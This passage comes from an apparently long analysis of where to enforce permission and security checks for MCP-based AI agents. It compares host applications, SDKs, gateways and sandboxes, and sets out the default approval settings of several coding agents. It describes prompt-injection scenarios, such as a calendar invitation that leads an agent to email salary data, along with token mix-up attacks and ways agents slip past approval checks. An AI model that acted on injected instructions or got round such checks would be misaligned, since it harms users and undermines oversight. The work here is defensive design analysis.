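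Other fixed rules would also fail, but in different places. "Never ask" suits the container but leaves the developer and the billing record unprotected. "Ask when the server labels the tool destructive" gives the same result as "always ask", because delete_file has that label in all three products.

### Risk that comes from combinations

Some harm comes from a combination of calls. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, uses "lethal trifecta" for an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Prompt injection can make such an agent read the private data and send it to an attacker. According to Model Context Protocol, researchers have demonstrated this with a hostile calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine.

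Whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on which other tools the agent has, and users routinely combine tools from several servers. The annotations post concludes that risk is a property of the session and not of any single server.

The strongest argument for enforcing checks in the host application may be that it handles all of an agent's tool calls. Each MCP server has its own client, so the client code that handles the calendar connection doesn't handle the email connection. The host application has both, along with any tools its developers built in directly, such as a coding assistant's command line. Calls to built-in tools never pass through an MCP SDK, so an SDK check on every MCP call would still miss an attack that reads a file through MCP and sends it out with a built-in tool.

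### What each enforcement point can see

In a review that draws on 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues compare six places where software can check a tool call. They base the comparison on how each kind of system works and did not run the same attacks against all six.

| Where the check runs | What it can use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Guard next to the model | Tool name, schema and arguments | Misses calls that take another route |
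| Guard in the software that runs the agent loop | The task, the steps so far and any sub-agents | Tied to one framework |
| Wrapper around a tool | The tool and its arguments | Blind to hidden side effects |
| Tool server or gateway | The object, the operation and the contents of the login token | May not know the task, or whether untrusted text prompted the call |
| Sandbox or operating system | Files, network connections and processes | Controls effects on the machine, not permissions inside an application |
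| The service that finally acts | The resource and the operation | Often sees only who holds the credential |

The guard next to the model is the only check whose listed limitation is that it can be bypassed entirely. If a sub-agent calls a tool by a path that doesn't go through the guard, the guard never runs. The other checks mostly fail because they lack information or cover only part of the system. For example, a gateway may allow a call with a valid token because nothing shows that a hostile document prompted the call.

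Surapani and colleagues conclude from the table that checks near the model have more information about the task but less power to stop the action than checks near the resource. The branch deletion showed the same trade-off.

The paper's table fits this only roughly. The guard next to the model has only the tool's name, schema and arguments, unless another component supplies a history of the task. The guard in the agent loop, one step further out, has much more information. The loop is therefore the better place for developers of a host application to put a check that depends on context.

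In the review's example of this trade-off, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The model proposes to look up the salary and then email it.

A wrapper around the email tool has the recipient's address, so it can enforce a rule against outside recipients. But it can't distinguish this email from one the user wanted to send to a client. A gateway in front of the email service receives a valid token and an outside address. Unless the token also carries a record of the original task, the gateway must refuse all outside email or let this one through.

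A guard in the agent loop can do better if it records where each piece of text came from. It has the user's request, which was only for a summary, and can trace the address to the invitation, so it can refuse the email without recognising the line in the invitation as an attack. But if a call bypasses the loop, only a check at the service can guarantee a refusal. Surapani and colleagues conclude that "no single placement both sees the workflow and controls the boundary", and recommend several layers.

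The table has no row for an SDK. In a client, SDK code would sit closest to the wrapper around a tool, and in a server it would sit with the tool server. The email case shows a difficulty with both places, which supports the argument against a fixed SDK rule. But it also counts against relying on the application alone, because a check in the agent loop, even one with rich context, can't stop calls that never reach it.

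The review's own advice shows how hard it is to write one rule for every product. It sorts actions by risk. Low-risk reads run with narrow permissions and logging, medium-risk operations go through a check at the server or gateway, and high-consequence actions need fresh approval from a person. Deletions are in the high-consequence group, so applying the advice literally would stall the nightly job, just as "always ask a human" did. Surapani and colleagues avoid this by calling the boundary a deployment decision, which leaves it to whoever runs the agent.

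### Having the context and using it

The argument so far shows who is able to decide well. It doesn't show that they do. OX's cases already gave reason for doubt.

The annotations post adds evidence from the Model Context Protocol project. In March 2026, the most common use of the labels was to decide whether to show a confirmation prompt, and the post reports little other use. Most clients treated installing a server as a sign that the user trusted it and made no finer distinctions. No client let users filter tools by label or showed the labels in approval prompts. The closest thing in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on. Some of this neglect is reasonable, because an untrusted server can mislabel its tools. But a company knows which servers are its own, and most clients gave it no way to use that knowledge.

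The conversation that gives the host application its advantage can also mislead it, because the conversation includes web pages and emails that strangers wrote. Zhou and Zhang answer that information may inform a decision without granting authority. A trusted directory can supply a colleague's address, but neither the directory nor a document the agent retrieved can approve sending that colleague more data. To apply this rule, developers have to track where information came from, as the guard in the calendar case did. If they rely on the model's own account of the task, the check depends on the model it is supposed to control.

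Good approval prompts take work too. Surapani and colleagues think that "Allow this action?" is nearly useless, because the user can't see what authority they are granting. They want a prompt to show the operation, its destination and arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. The user should then be able to approve once, narrow the permission, edit the arguments or refuse. Only the application can display all this, so every product's developers have to build it, which is a lot to ask of a small open-source team.

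The argument also doesn't fully support its conclusion, because it applies only to fixed SDK rules, which no application can change. An SDK could still provide a default that developers can override, or a standard hook through which they supply the decision.

The specification's concession about consent has a similar gap, because it covers only what a protocol can enforce. An SDK runs inside the application, so it could hold back a call until the application's code returned a decision. This wouldn't prove that a person had made the decision, and the engineers with the nightly job would have their code return yes. But developers would have to choose to skip approval, whereas now they can leave it out because they never thought about it.

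### Checks that need no product context

Some checks have the same correct answer in all three products. The clearest example is checking a login token's audience, which is the server the token is meant for. A login server can record the audience in each token it issues. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an MCP server to reject any token that wasn't issued for it.

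Suppose a company's agent connects to an outside calendar server and to the company's payroll server, and the calendar server's operator dishonestly presents the agent's calendar token to the payroll server. The payroll server will let the operator in if it accepts any genuine token from the company's login system, but will refuse if it checks the token's audience, which names the calendar server.

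The check compares the audience in the token with the server's own identifier, which a developer has to supply once. After that, the check works the same way whether the agent is a coding assistant, a nightly job or a customer-service agent. There is no good reason for the payroll server to accept the calendar token in any product, so a fixed rule blocks no legitimate requests.

The specification already contains other fixed blocking rules that require no judgement about users or tasks. A client MUST refuse to continue a login if the login server doesn't advertise support for PKCE, a method that stops a thief from using an intercepted login code. A client that connects over HTTP MUST also drop any tool whose instructions for copying arguments into message headers are malformed, while keeping the server's other tools.

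Shared code could enforce only part of one login rule. Some MCP servers forward logins to another company's service, where they use a single fixed identity. Such a server MUST get the user's consent for each newly registered client before it forwards the login. Shared code could detect missing consent and stop the login, but somebody still has to ask the user.

These checks have limited reach. Authorization is optional in Model Context Protocol and isn't meant for stdio servers, so the audience check doesn't protect the local programs in OX's report. Where the check does apply, it confirms only that the token has reached the right server. The customer-service agent's token would pass the check, and the agent could still delete the billing record.

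## The case for enforcement in the shared SDK

A rule like the audience check gives the same answer in every product, so SDK maintainers can write it once for everybody who builds on their code. People who favour enforcement in the SDK want to treat more checks this way because most developers keep a library's default settings, and many who build agents are not security specialists. A change to the SDK also reaches every product that installs the new version, including those whose developers would not have read a warning in the documentation.

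The repeated mistakes in OX Security's cases and the low use of GitHub's read-only mode are consistent with this, although many who left that mode off presumably wanted an agent that could write.

### Why a default should refuse

The theory comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that set out eight design principles for secure systems. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless someone has granted it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which people outside can't use to get in and people inside may use only in an emergency.

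The principle exists because developers make mistakes. If a system refuses access by default, a mistake usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains until somebody fixes it. A similar mistake in a system that allows access by default lets an intruder in, and nobody complains because everything seems to work.

Suppose the developer of the payroll server forgets to enter the server's identifier, which the audience check needs. One SDK might skip the check when the identifier is missing. The server would then pass all its tests and later accept the calendar operator's token. Another SDK might reject every token until the developer enters the identifier, which would reveal the mistake on the first test login.

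Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object. They were also wary of relying on an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. An SDK handles every message on its connection, so its maintainers can apply a check to all of them. A developer who adds the check by hand has to remember it everywhere the program makes a call. But an agent's built-in tools don't use the connection, so an SDK check covers only part of what the agent does.

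The same 1975 list also contains a principle that favours putting checks in each application. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that all users share and depend on, partly because a shared mechanism has to satisfy everyone. The same objection applies to a fixed SDK rule about deletions, which would have to suit every application.

### Average failures and simultaneous ones

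Including a check in the SDK by default can reduce the number of exposed applications, though not to zero. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 applications need a certain check. If the SDK leaves it out and developers add it to 60% of the applications, 400 are exposed. If the SDK includes it by default and developers switch it off in 10% of them, 100 are exposed.

A defect in the shared check could leave all 1,000 applications exposed, not just the 100 that had switched it off. If the chance of a defect is 5%, the expected number of exposed applications is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 145.

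| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Exposed if the shared check works | Exposed if it is defective | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Check on by default in the SDK | 100 | 1,000 | 145 |
| Same default, and 60% also keep their own check | 40 | 400 | 58 |

The shared default exposes far fewer applications on average, but its bad case is worse than anything likely to happen without it. If 1,000 developers decide independently, the number of exposed applications almost always falls between 350 and 450. With the shared default, there is a one-in-twenty chance that a defect exposes every application at once, and an attacker who finds it can use it against all of them. The maintainers can fix the defect for every application with one release, but each stays exposed until its developers install it.

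With these numbers, the shared default keeps its lower average unless the chance of a defect exceeds one in three. This advantage is more sensitive to how many developers switch the default off. With the 5% chance of a defect, it disappears once about 37% opt out. The opt-out rate will stay well below that for a check that suits nearly every product, but it may not for one that keeps interrupting legitimate work. Product context therefore affects the calculation through the opt-out rate.

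The last row of the table assumes that developers keep their own checks as a second layer, and that those who switch off the default are as likely as others to have one. This is probably optimistic, because a developer who learns that the SDK performs a check has less reason to write another. The first row is also optimistic, because it assumes that every hand-written check works, and Flowise's did not.

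The calculation also gives every application equal weight. But the developers who switch off a restriction on local programs will often be those who let users choose the programs, and their applications may carry much of the risk.

### Certificate checks

The best-documented precedent comes from TLS (formerly SSL), the protocol that encrypts secure web connections. When a program opens a TLS connection, the server presents a certificate. The program must check that a trusted authority signed the certificate and that it names the intended server. Without these checks, the program may have an encrypted connection to an attacker.

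*The most dangerous code in the world* (Georgiev, Iyengar et al., 2012) found that many security-critical programs outside web browsers didn't validate SSL certificates properly. The affected software included Amazon's Java library for its EC2 cloud service, every cloud client built on it, and the SDKs that online shops used to send payment details to Amazon and PayPal.

The encryption code was mostly sound, but Edge (2012) reported for the Linux news site LWN that the libraries' interfaces were so poor that developers commonly misused them. *Certificate Validation with OpenSSL* (nabla-c0d3, 2012) quotes the paper's complaint about "a confusing array of settings and options" and makes the same criticism of OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library.

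One option in curl, a library that programs use to transfer data, shows how this happened. The option controlled whether the name in the certificate had to match the server. It took three values, of which 2 was the full check and 1 was a weaker one. Stenberg (2012), curl's main author, explains in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, a mailing-list message named after the paper, that several developers had treated the option as a yes-or-no switch. They set it to "true", which the computer stores as 1, and got the weaker check. The library already used the full check by default, so these developers weakened it while trying to turn it on.

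A good default therefore needs an interface that makes it hard to weaken the check by accident. The study also reports that a broken certificate check in Amazon's shared EC2 library made every client built on it insecure at once. The evidence supports putting the check in a shared library only if the maintainers get it right and keep testing it.

Python later changed a default of this kind. *PEP 476* (Gaynor, 2014), a proposal to the language's maintainers, pointed out that Python's standard web clients encrypted their connections without checking the server's certificate. Python switched the check on in versions 2.7.9, 3.4.3 and 3.5. The code change also replaced a documentation warning that one affected module "does not do any verification" with a statement that it now performs the necessary checks. Python's fix went further than the documentation change that followed OX's report.

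The switch caused problems that some people had foreseen. Coghlan (2014), in *PEP 476*, a reply on the developers' mailing list, warned that many organisations skipped certificate checks inside their own networks, which he thought was a terrible idea but a very common one. Python's *PEP 493* later confirmed the problem for administrators whose internal servers used self-signed certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. It proposed tools that let them install a newer Python 2.7 release without accepting the new default. Otherwise, an administrator who couldn't yet fix the certificates might have put off the whole update and missed its other fixes.

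Python's *Request for pronouncement on PEP 493* proposes the migration tools but still describes the new default as correct. Its long-term answer is for organisations to update their internal certificates. That lets an administrator keep the check running and change only which certificates it accepts.

### Automatic escaping

Web frameworks went through a similar change. If a website inserts a visitor's comment into a page unaltered, a script in the comment can run in other visitors' browsers, an attack called cross-site scripting. The usual defence is escaping, which converts characters with a special meaning in web pages, such as angle brackets, into codes that the browser displays as plain text.

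Web developers once had to escape each value inserted into a page by hand, and one omission was enough for an attack. Django, a Python web framework, has escaped inserted values by default since version 1.0 in 2008, and Ruby on Rails since version 3 in 2010. Developers have to mark any raw page code they want to insert. In React, a library for building web interfaces, the property for inserting raw code is called dangerouslySetInnerHTML. OX's researchers proposed the same kind of name for a flag in the MCP SDKs.

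Automatic escaping works because a template separates the developer's text from the data. The developer marks where values go in the page, so the framework can escape only those values. An MCP SDK has no such separation for the commands that start local programs, but its maintainers could ask developers to supply one. Python's LiteralString type, for example, is for text written directly in the source code, and a type checker can warn when a program passes other text in its place. Products that let users add their own servers would still need an exception.

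Escaping can make a comment safe to display, but it doesn't make a link safe to click, because a harmful web address may contain none of the characters that escaping changes. A developer who takes "the framework escapes everything" literally may miss this.

Certificate checking and escaping suited a library for much the same reasons. The right answer hardly varied between applications, and the library had the information it needed. A certificate check, for example, compares the certificate with the server name the application asked for, and the library has both. When the library was too strict, it produced a visible error or oddly displayed text, which a developer could notice and fix. The exceptions were narrow enough for a developer to declare explicitly.

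Checking a token's audience meets these conditions, but asking a person to approve every deletion does not, because whether approval is needed varies and the SDK lacks the information to decide. Starting local programs meets them only partly. An SDK can refuse to start one until a developer opts in, but it can't evaluate the command after that.

### Secure MCP

The missing facts could be sent with each call. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a Secure Model Context Protocol, which would add five components to MCP. In its running example, a company analyst asks a reporting agent for North American sales figures.

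The first component is a registry. Every user, agent, server and data source gets a 32-character identity code and a digital credential, and only registered parties may take part. An agent's entry also records fingerprints of its code or model, and a significant change triggers an update to the entry.

The second is mutual authentication. The agent and the sales tool each prove who they are, and the side that verifies a credential checks that it is still valid and covers the request.

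The third is a security context, a set of fields sent with each call. In the example, these fields show that an analyst delegated the task to the reporting agent, that the risk level is medium and that the data is internal. The tool's description specifies which organisations, roles and agents may use it.

The fourth is a policy engine, a separate program that compares the context with the organisation's rules. The tool service passes the request to the engine and must carry out its decision. The engine can permit the call, deny it or permit it with conditions. The analyst gets the figures on condition that the service groups them, removes personal details and limits them to 5,000 rows.

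The fifth is a signed audit log that links each decision to the person, the agents and the earlier calls in the chain. The example tool requires the service to keep entries for at least 365 days.

The design separates the rule from the place that enforces it, so products don't all have to follow one fixed rule. It also gives the tool's side some of the context it normally lacks. For example, a policy could require a verified person in the chain before the agent uses a sensitive function.

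But a signature proves only who supplied a field, so a signed field can still be wrong. In the example of the calendar invitation with instructions to look up a salary and email it to a stranger, the user, the assistant and the delegation between them would all be genuine. The policy engine could stop the email only if the organisation had a rule against such recipients or if an earlier component had marked the request as risky. The assistant's own software builds the request, so that software would have to detect the problem first.

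The evaluation doesn't establish how well any of this would work. Hou and colleagues give one worked use case and a table that pairs 26 kinds of risk with the components meant to reduce them. They don't report building the system, attacking it or measuring how much it slows a call. In the table, they claim that policy checks "ensure" that hostile prompts can't induce undesired behaviour, but no experiment supports this.

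The design would also take a lot of organising, because somebody has to run the registry and examine the applicants. Connecting the registries of different organisations is one of the long-term goals. A company could adopt the scheme for its own servers much sooner than the public could for strangers' servers. Part of the design would also need reworking, because it ties its security context to sessions, which MCP removed from the protocol a few months later.

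### What the July 2026 revision tightened

The Model Context Protocol project has made narrower changes. Its 28 July 2026 revision includes six proposals on authorization. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, stresses that none introduces a fundamentally new concept. They apply established practice from OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind most "log in with" buttons, to agents that connect to many servers.

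The clearest security gain is a defence against the mix-up attack. Suppose a user connects an agent to an honest payroll server and a malicious calendar server, each with its own login server. The user starts logging in to the calendar, but the calendar's login server redirects the browser to the payroll login page. The user logs in there, and the payroll login server returns a code to the client. The client still has a calendar login in progress, so it sends the payroll code to the calendar's login server. According to Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, the attacker needs the client "to attribute a response to the wrong server".

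To prevent this, the client must record its chosen login server before it opens the browser, according to the draft Model Context Protocol specification. If the response names its issuer, the client MUST compare that name with the recorded one before it redeems the code. In the example, the names differ and the login stops. An SDK can run this check in any product because the check needs only the two names.

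The protection is still incomplete. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a login server name itself in its response, and the client has nothing to compare if the name is missing. MCP's maintainers can't fix this in an SDK because another company usually writes the login server. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced with the release candidate that a future version will expect clients to reject responses without the name.

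A client MUST also store the credentials that identify it under the name of the login server that issued them, and MUST NOT use them with a different one. If an MCP server moves to a new login server, the client has to register again.

The other four proposals mostly make logins work more reliably. One requires a client that registers itself automatically to state its application type, because login servers often assumed that a desktop program was a website and rejected its return address. The same release deprecated that method of registration, so this rule may matter less over time. The remaining three clarify how clients find a login server's details, renew access and ask for further permissions.

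Some changes outside authorization also made the protocol require checks that were previously left to each product. A server may now ask the user for something only while it is handling a request from the client, which earlier versions only recommended. A server must also reject a message whose headers don't match its body, so that an attacker can't show a gateway a harmless tool name and give the server a different one. These rules are the same for every product, and an SDK can enforce them without knowing the user's task.

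Removing sessions ended the risk of attackers stealing session identifiers, but it also gave server developers new work. Akamai's report on the release, *The New MCP Specification* (Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri), points out that clients now hold information that servers used to keep. When a server pauses to ask a question, it can give the client a record of the unfinished task, which the client sends back with the answer.

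A sample message in the release candidate's announcement illustrates the danger. In it, a server asks whether to delete three files and attaches such a record. The record looks scrambled, but anyone can decode it and read the list of files it contains. A dishonest client could replace one of the names before returning the record, and a server that trusted the list would delete a file it had not asked about.

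The specification warns developers to verify these records but doesn't standardise a method, according to Zavodchik and colleagues. SDK maintainers could supply one, since signing a record and checking the signature work the same way for any tool. The signed part should also include the user's identity, which the server's developer has to provide. Otherwise, one user could send back another's record. According to Park, the proposal gives similar guidance for the identifiers that replaced sessions, which should be opaque and have rules for when they expire.

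Other new duties are less suited to a library. Clients can attach unsigned extra data to a message, such as a claim to be an administrator, and a server that doesn't verify the claim might accept it. A developer can copy a password or API key into a header, where every program along the route can read it. Long-running tasks let someone start expensive work with one request and then disconnect. An SDK could set a conservative limit on such tasks, but the right limit depends on what the work costs and who pays for it.

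### An SDK runs inside the application

An SDK can't contain the application that uses it. The two run in the same process with the same rights, so the application can start a program by calling the operating system directly. Its developers can also install a modified copy of the library. Complete mediation requires a mechanism that programs can't avoid, so an SDK can't provide it for its own application.

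This objection is right that an SDK check cannot contain malicious code or an agent that can run any command. Such an agent might edit the setting that turns the check off, just as Windsurf's agent could edit its list of servers. Containment requires a limit outside the process, in a sandbox or at the service.

A default check in the SDK still helps prevent mistakes. The developers of LangFlow and Letta called the SDK's normal launching function, so any check inside it would have run. An attacker who can only send text to an application also has to use whatever code the developers wrote. Bypassing the default takes a deliberate decision by someone who controls the program, and most of the errors in OX's report involved no such decision.

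The objection is also weaker on the server's side of a connection, because a client can't alter the code that runs in somebody else's MCP server. If the payroll server's SDK rejects tokens with the wrong audience, the calendar's operator can't switch that check off by writing a different client. The check is a real boundary for requests that arrive through MCP, although the server's own developers could remove it. A web page or an internal script that reaches the same payroll data would need its own protection.

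### Messages and the actions that follow

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, raises a broader objection that applies to both sides of the connection. A protocol's role ends when the recipient accepts a message, and the harm comes from what the recipient does next. A client might approve a call to a tool named run_report with no way to find out that the tool also deletes old records. Fatmi adds that an agent can often reach the same resource through another protocol or SDK, so a check built into one leaves the other routes open.

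His alternative, from the company Faramesh Labs, decides whether to allow an action just before it takes effect. Software first converts each request into a standard form, so that "deploy payments to production" gives the same result whichever tool format the agent used. A policy engine then permits, defers or denies the request. The executor, which carries out the action, accepts a request only with a signed approval for that exact action, and nothing runs if the engine fails.

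Fatmi tested a prototype on one Apple M1 computer, where the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds. In 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly and another 10,000 through a different SDK, the executor refused every request that lacked an approval. This supports his point about alternative routes, since a check at the executor doesn't depend on which SDK the agent used.

The tests do not fully support the claim that nothing can bypass the system. Fatmi defines coverage as the share of attempts that either did not run or had a valid approval, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation. By that formula, about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid approval. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately injected during the test, but this is hard to reconcile with the perfect results for direct calls. He also defines protocol checks and checks inside individual tools as baselines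 and rates both as partially resistant to bypass, but he reports no measured comparison with either.

Fatmi also assumes that whatever carries out the action obeys the prototype's decision, so someone has to build the approval check into every executor. If a developer gives an agent an ordinary command line without that check, the agent can act without approval. Fatmi excludes the question of whether the user wanted the action, so moving the check closer to the effect doesn't recover the missing context.

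His objection holds against SDK rules meant to control what a tool call does. A client's SDK can't guarantee that an approved call won't delete anything, and a policy based on tool names relies on the tool's author to describe it honestly. The objection has much less force against rules about the message itself. The SDK has the whole message, so it can check whether a token names this server, whether a login response came from the expected issuer, and whether a header matches the body.

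SDK maintainers could also use part of Fatmi's design. In an MCP server, SDK code already runs between the incoming request and the tool's own code, so it is a convenient place to require a signed approval. The server's developers would still have to decide whose approvals to accept, and they would have to close any other route to the same data.

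## How agent products and frameworks set permissions in practice

The usual reason for letting each product's developers set permissions is that products differ in their users and tasks. If that explains why permission models vary, products that do the same job should have similar defaults. Coding assistants are a good test because several companies make similar ones. Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Visual Studio Code with GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) and Cursor all edit a developer's files, run commands on the developer's machine and call MCP tools. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents that may run unattended, is a useful contrast.

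### Default settings compared

The table shows each product's default behavior. The Claude Code entries come from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, and the Codex entries from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Model Context Protocol*. The Visual Studio Code (VS Code) entries come from Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* and *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, and the Cursor entries from Cursor's *Run Modes*. The LangGraph entries come from Mellafe Zuvic's *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of public source code.

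Documentation describes how a product is supposed to behave, but many people change the settings, and there may be no representative survey of which settings they choose. The documentation also dates from May to November 2026, and these products change quickly, so some differences may only reflect timing.

| Product and date | New MCP server | MCP tool call | Remembered approvals | Sandbox | Turning checks off |
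|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 23 Sep 2026 | At least one user click in OX Security's tests | A second model reviews it on Pro, Max and Team plans; the user does on Enterprise plans | Rules in settings files | Optional, for terminal commands | One launch option skips nearly all prompts; rules that forbid a tool still apply |
| Codex, 26 May and 7 Jun 2026 | A project's own server settings load only if the user trusts the project | The user approves calls to tools labelled destructive | For a session, or by tool or server in a settings file | On, with no network access | One option removes the prompts; another also removes the sandbox |
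| VS Code with Copilot, 18 Nov 2026 | Trusting a project covers its servers; others may bring a separate prompt | The user approves it unless a setting already allows it | Once, for a session or always, depending on the tool | Optional, for terminal commands | "Allow all" removes the prompts but leaves any active sandbox |
| Cursor, 24 Nov 2026 | At least one user click in OX Security's tests | A second model reviews it unless the tool is on the user's allowlist | Allowlist | On for terminal commands where possible | "Run Everything" removes the model review and the sandbox |
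| LangGraph, code from June 2026 | The developer adds tools in code | Runs if the tool exists and the arguments have the right form | None | Outside the audit | No approval step to remove |

The two entries from OX Security come from tests in which an agent edited the MCP settings. In those tests, Windsurf started the new server without a click from the user.

The sandboxes in the table confine only the commands that an agent runs in a terminal. Calls to MCP servers don't go through the terminal, so the protection for MCP tools comes mostly from whoever reviews the call.

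If the server labels its delete_file tool as destructive, agent products and frameworks respond differently to the earlier request to delete exports/march.csv. LangGraph deletes the file without a check. Codex asks the developer for approval, as does VS Code unless the developer has already approved the tool. Cursor sends the call to a second model for review. Claude Code does the same on a Team plan, where the reviewing model is instructed to block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, but on an Enterprise plan it asks the developer.

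### Differences that the use explains

Some of this variation makes sense given where the agents run. Cursor never asks for approval when its agents run in the cloud, because each has its own machine. Codex's cloud version runs in isolated containers, and OpenAI removes any stored passwords and keys before the agent starts work. Both setups resemble the nightly job in its disposable container.

OpenAI's advice on permissions for Codex also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. It recommends letting the agent edit files if the folder is under version control, which keeps earlier copies, and starting with read-only access if it isn't.

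Anthropic's Claude Code has a mode for automated jobs that allows read-only actions and pre-approved tools and denies everything else, so the job never stalls waiting for approval. Another mode skips nearly all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated environment. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in that mode with full administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox.

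In all these cases the product's behaviour depends on where the agent runs, who is present and what can be recovered. We would expect this kind of variation if the argument for leaving enforcement to applications is right.

### Differences between products that do the same job

The largest remaining difference is who reviews a risky call by default. A person reviews it in Codex and VS Code, while a second model reviews it in Cursor and on three of Claude Code's plans. Codex and VS Code also offer model review, and users of Cursor and Claude Code can choose to review calls themselves. The four companies chose these different defaults for similar users.

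Anthropic and Cursor also changed their defaults. On 22 May 2026, Cursor stopped offering new users a mode that asked before every call, and a week later it made model review the recommended default. Earlier versions of Claude Code asked the user by default. Programmers' needs probably didn't change much in that time, so the makers may have come to trust the reviewing models more, or the prompts less. By contrast, Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* still lists a mode for its coding agent, Agentforce Vibes, that asks before every call, including reads.

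Even the products that use model review give the reviewer different information. Anthropic removes tool results before the reviewing model receives the conversation, so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence it directly. Cursor's reviewing model can open files on the developer's machine, such as a script that a command would run. It can then see what the script does, but hostile text in the script could influence its decision. Nothing about the two companies' customers obviously favours one design over the other.

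The sandboxes also differ in the network and file access they allow. Codex gives sandboxed commands no network access by default. Cursor allows network access only to a built-in list of addresses that programmers often need, including GitHub. This saves the user from approving every software download, but an agent under an attacker's influence might be able to send data to a permitted site. Cursor also lets its agent read files outside the project without approval by default, and added an option to restrict this only in October 2026. In automatic mode, Claude Code asks the user only the first time its agent tries such a read.

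Similar controls can also have different effects. In Codex, the "yolo" option turns off both the approval prompts and the sandbox. The VS Code command of the same name turns off only the prompts, so any active sandbox keeps working. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids a tool blocks it in every mode. In VS Code, setting a terminal command to "false" only requires the user to approve it, though Copilot may still run a read-only or sandboxed command without asking. A developer who moves between these products could easily expect more protection than they get.

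VS Code provides the clearest comparison because the same developer can run Copilot's agent, Claude or Codex on the same project and machine, and each agent has its own permission modes. Microsoft disables the Claude and Codex agents when a company manages Copilot's settings centrally, presumably because the company's rules don't carry over to them. The company knows its users and tasks, but it can't write one set of rules that all three agents will follow.

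Different needs don't explain most of these differences, though the differences may reflect real disagreement about what works. That weakens the claim that developers' knowledge of their products shapes their permission models. But it doesn't show that an MCP SDK should set the defaults instead. An SDK doesn't control terminal commands or sandboxes, and it can't choose a suitable reviewer. It could standardize some smaller things, such as whether an MCP call waits for a decision and how a client treats a tool without labels.

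### Tools without labels, and checks that missed MCP

MCP servers label their tools with four hints: whether the tool only reads, whether it may do irreversible damage, whether repeating a call has the same result, and whether it interacts with outside systems. According to *The Writes Mode*, a post on a personal blog (Vaughan, 2026), a client should assume by default that an unlabelled tool can change things, may do irreversible damage and interacts with outside systems.

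According to Vaughan, Codex follows these defaults and requires approval for unlabelled tools. OpenAI promises only that Codex will ask for approval when a tool is labelled destructive, even if other labels suggest the tool is harmless. This handles contradictory labels, but not a server that falsely labels a deletion tool as read-only. Codex's optional model review might not catch that either, because OpenAI sends the reviewer only calls that already need approval. Cursor, by contrast, sends its reviewer every MCP call that isn't on the allowlist.

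At first, Codex showed these prompts only for OpenAI's own app connections. A later change, recorded in a copy of the Codex code called *Agent IDE*, removed that restriction, so a tool on an MCP server the user had added could also trigger a prompt if its labels indicated side effects.

Prompts cause a different problem when nobody is there to answer. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex CLI 0.125.0-alpha.3 cancels MCP tool calls under read-only/workspace-write sandbox*, a user describes running Codex unattended and asking it to use a read-only MCP tool. Codex reported that the user had cancelled the call. The same thing happened with a documentation server from OpenAI, so the user's own server was probably not the cause. This is one person's report about a pre-release version, but a company could have the same problem with an overnight job.

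On 16 April 2026, OpenAI's developers added an approval setting for whole servers to Codex, according to the history of *Configuration*, a page in the Codex code repository. Codex first checks for a setting for the individual tool, then for one for the server, and otherwise uses its automatic behaviour. In OpenAI's sample settings, the tools of a server that controls a web browser prompt for approval by default, but the tool that opens a page is approved in advance.

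The April change lets users override the default for unlabelled tools but keeps the default the same. The override helps a company that runs its own unlabelled server, because the company can approve all the tools together without waiting for labels. But a user can also approve all the tools on a stranger's server this way.

Agno, another agent framework, let developers list tools that needed human confirmation, but the setting didn't work properly for MCP tools. On 29 January, Agno announced in a release note, *Enforce human approval for MCP tool calls* (2026), that confirmation "now correctly applies" to them. Before the fix, an agent might have called an MCP payment tool without asking for confirmation, even though the developer had put it on the list. The note doesn't give the number of users affected or how long the fault lasted.

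This case supports both sides of the placement argument because a fault in shared code undid developers' correct decisions, and a single release then repaired it. Codex and Agno each had a working approval check that didn't cover every kind of tool. When a product adds an MCP connection, the agent gets a new route to its tools, and someone has to make sure the existing checks cover that route.

### What frameworks do with a valid-looking call

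A framework's default matters most when the developer hasn't added any checks. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher in Chile, audited fixed versions of the public code for three projects: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex (another agent framework), and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

The audit separates two kinds of control. Capability gating determines which tools an agent has, and per-call authorization determines whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values. For example, a support agent may have a refund tool, but there should be limits on how much it can refund and to which accounts. All three projects provided capability gating, but by default none of them checked a call's values against a rule to decide whether to run the tool.

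When a model calls a tool, LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. Developers can attach functions that observe a call but can't reliably stop it. LangChain also has a component that asks for human approval, but the developer has to add it. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then runs it with the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns a message saying so to the model and doesn't treat the attempt as a possible attack.

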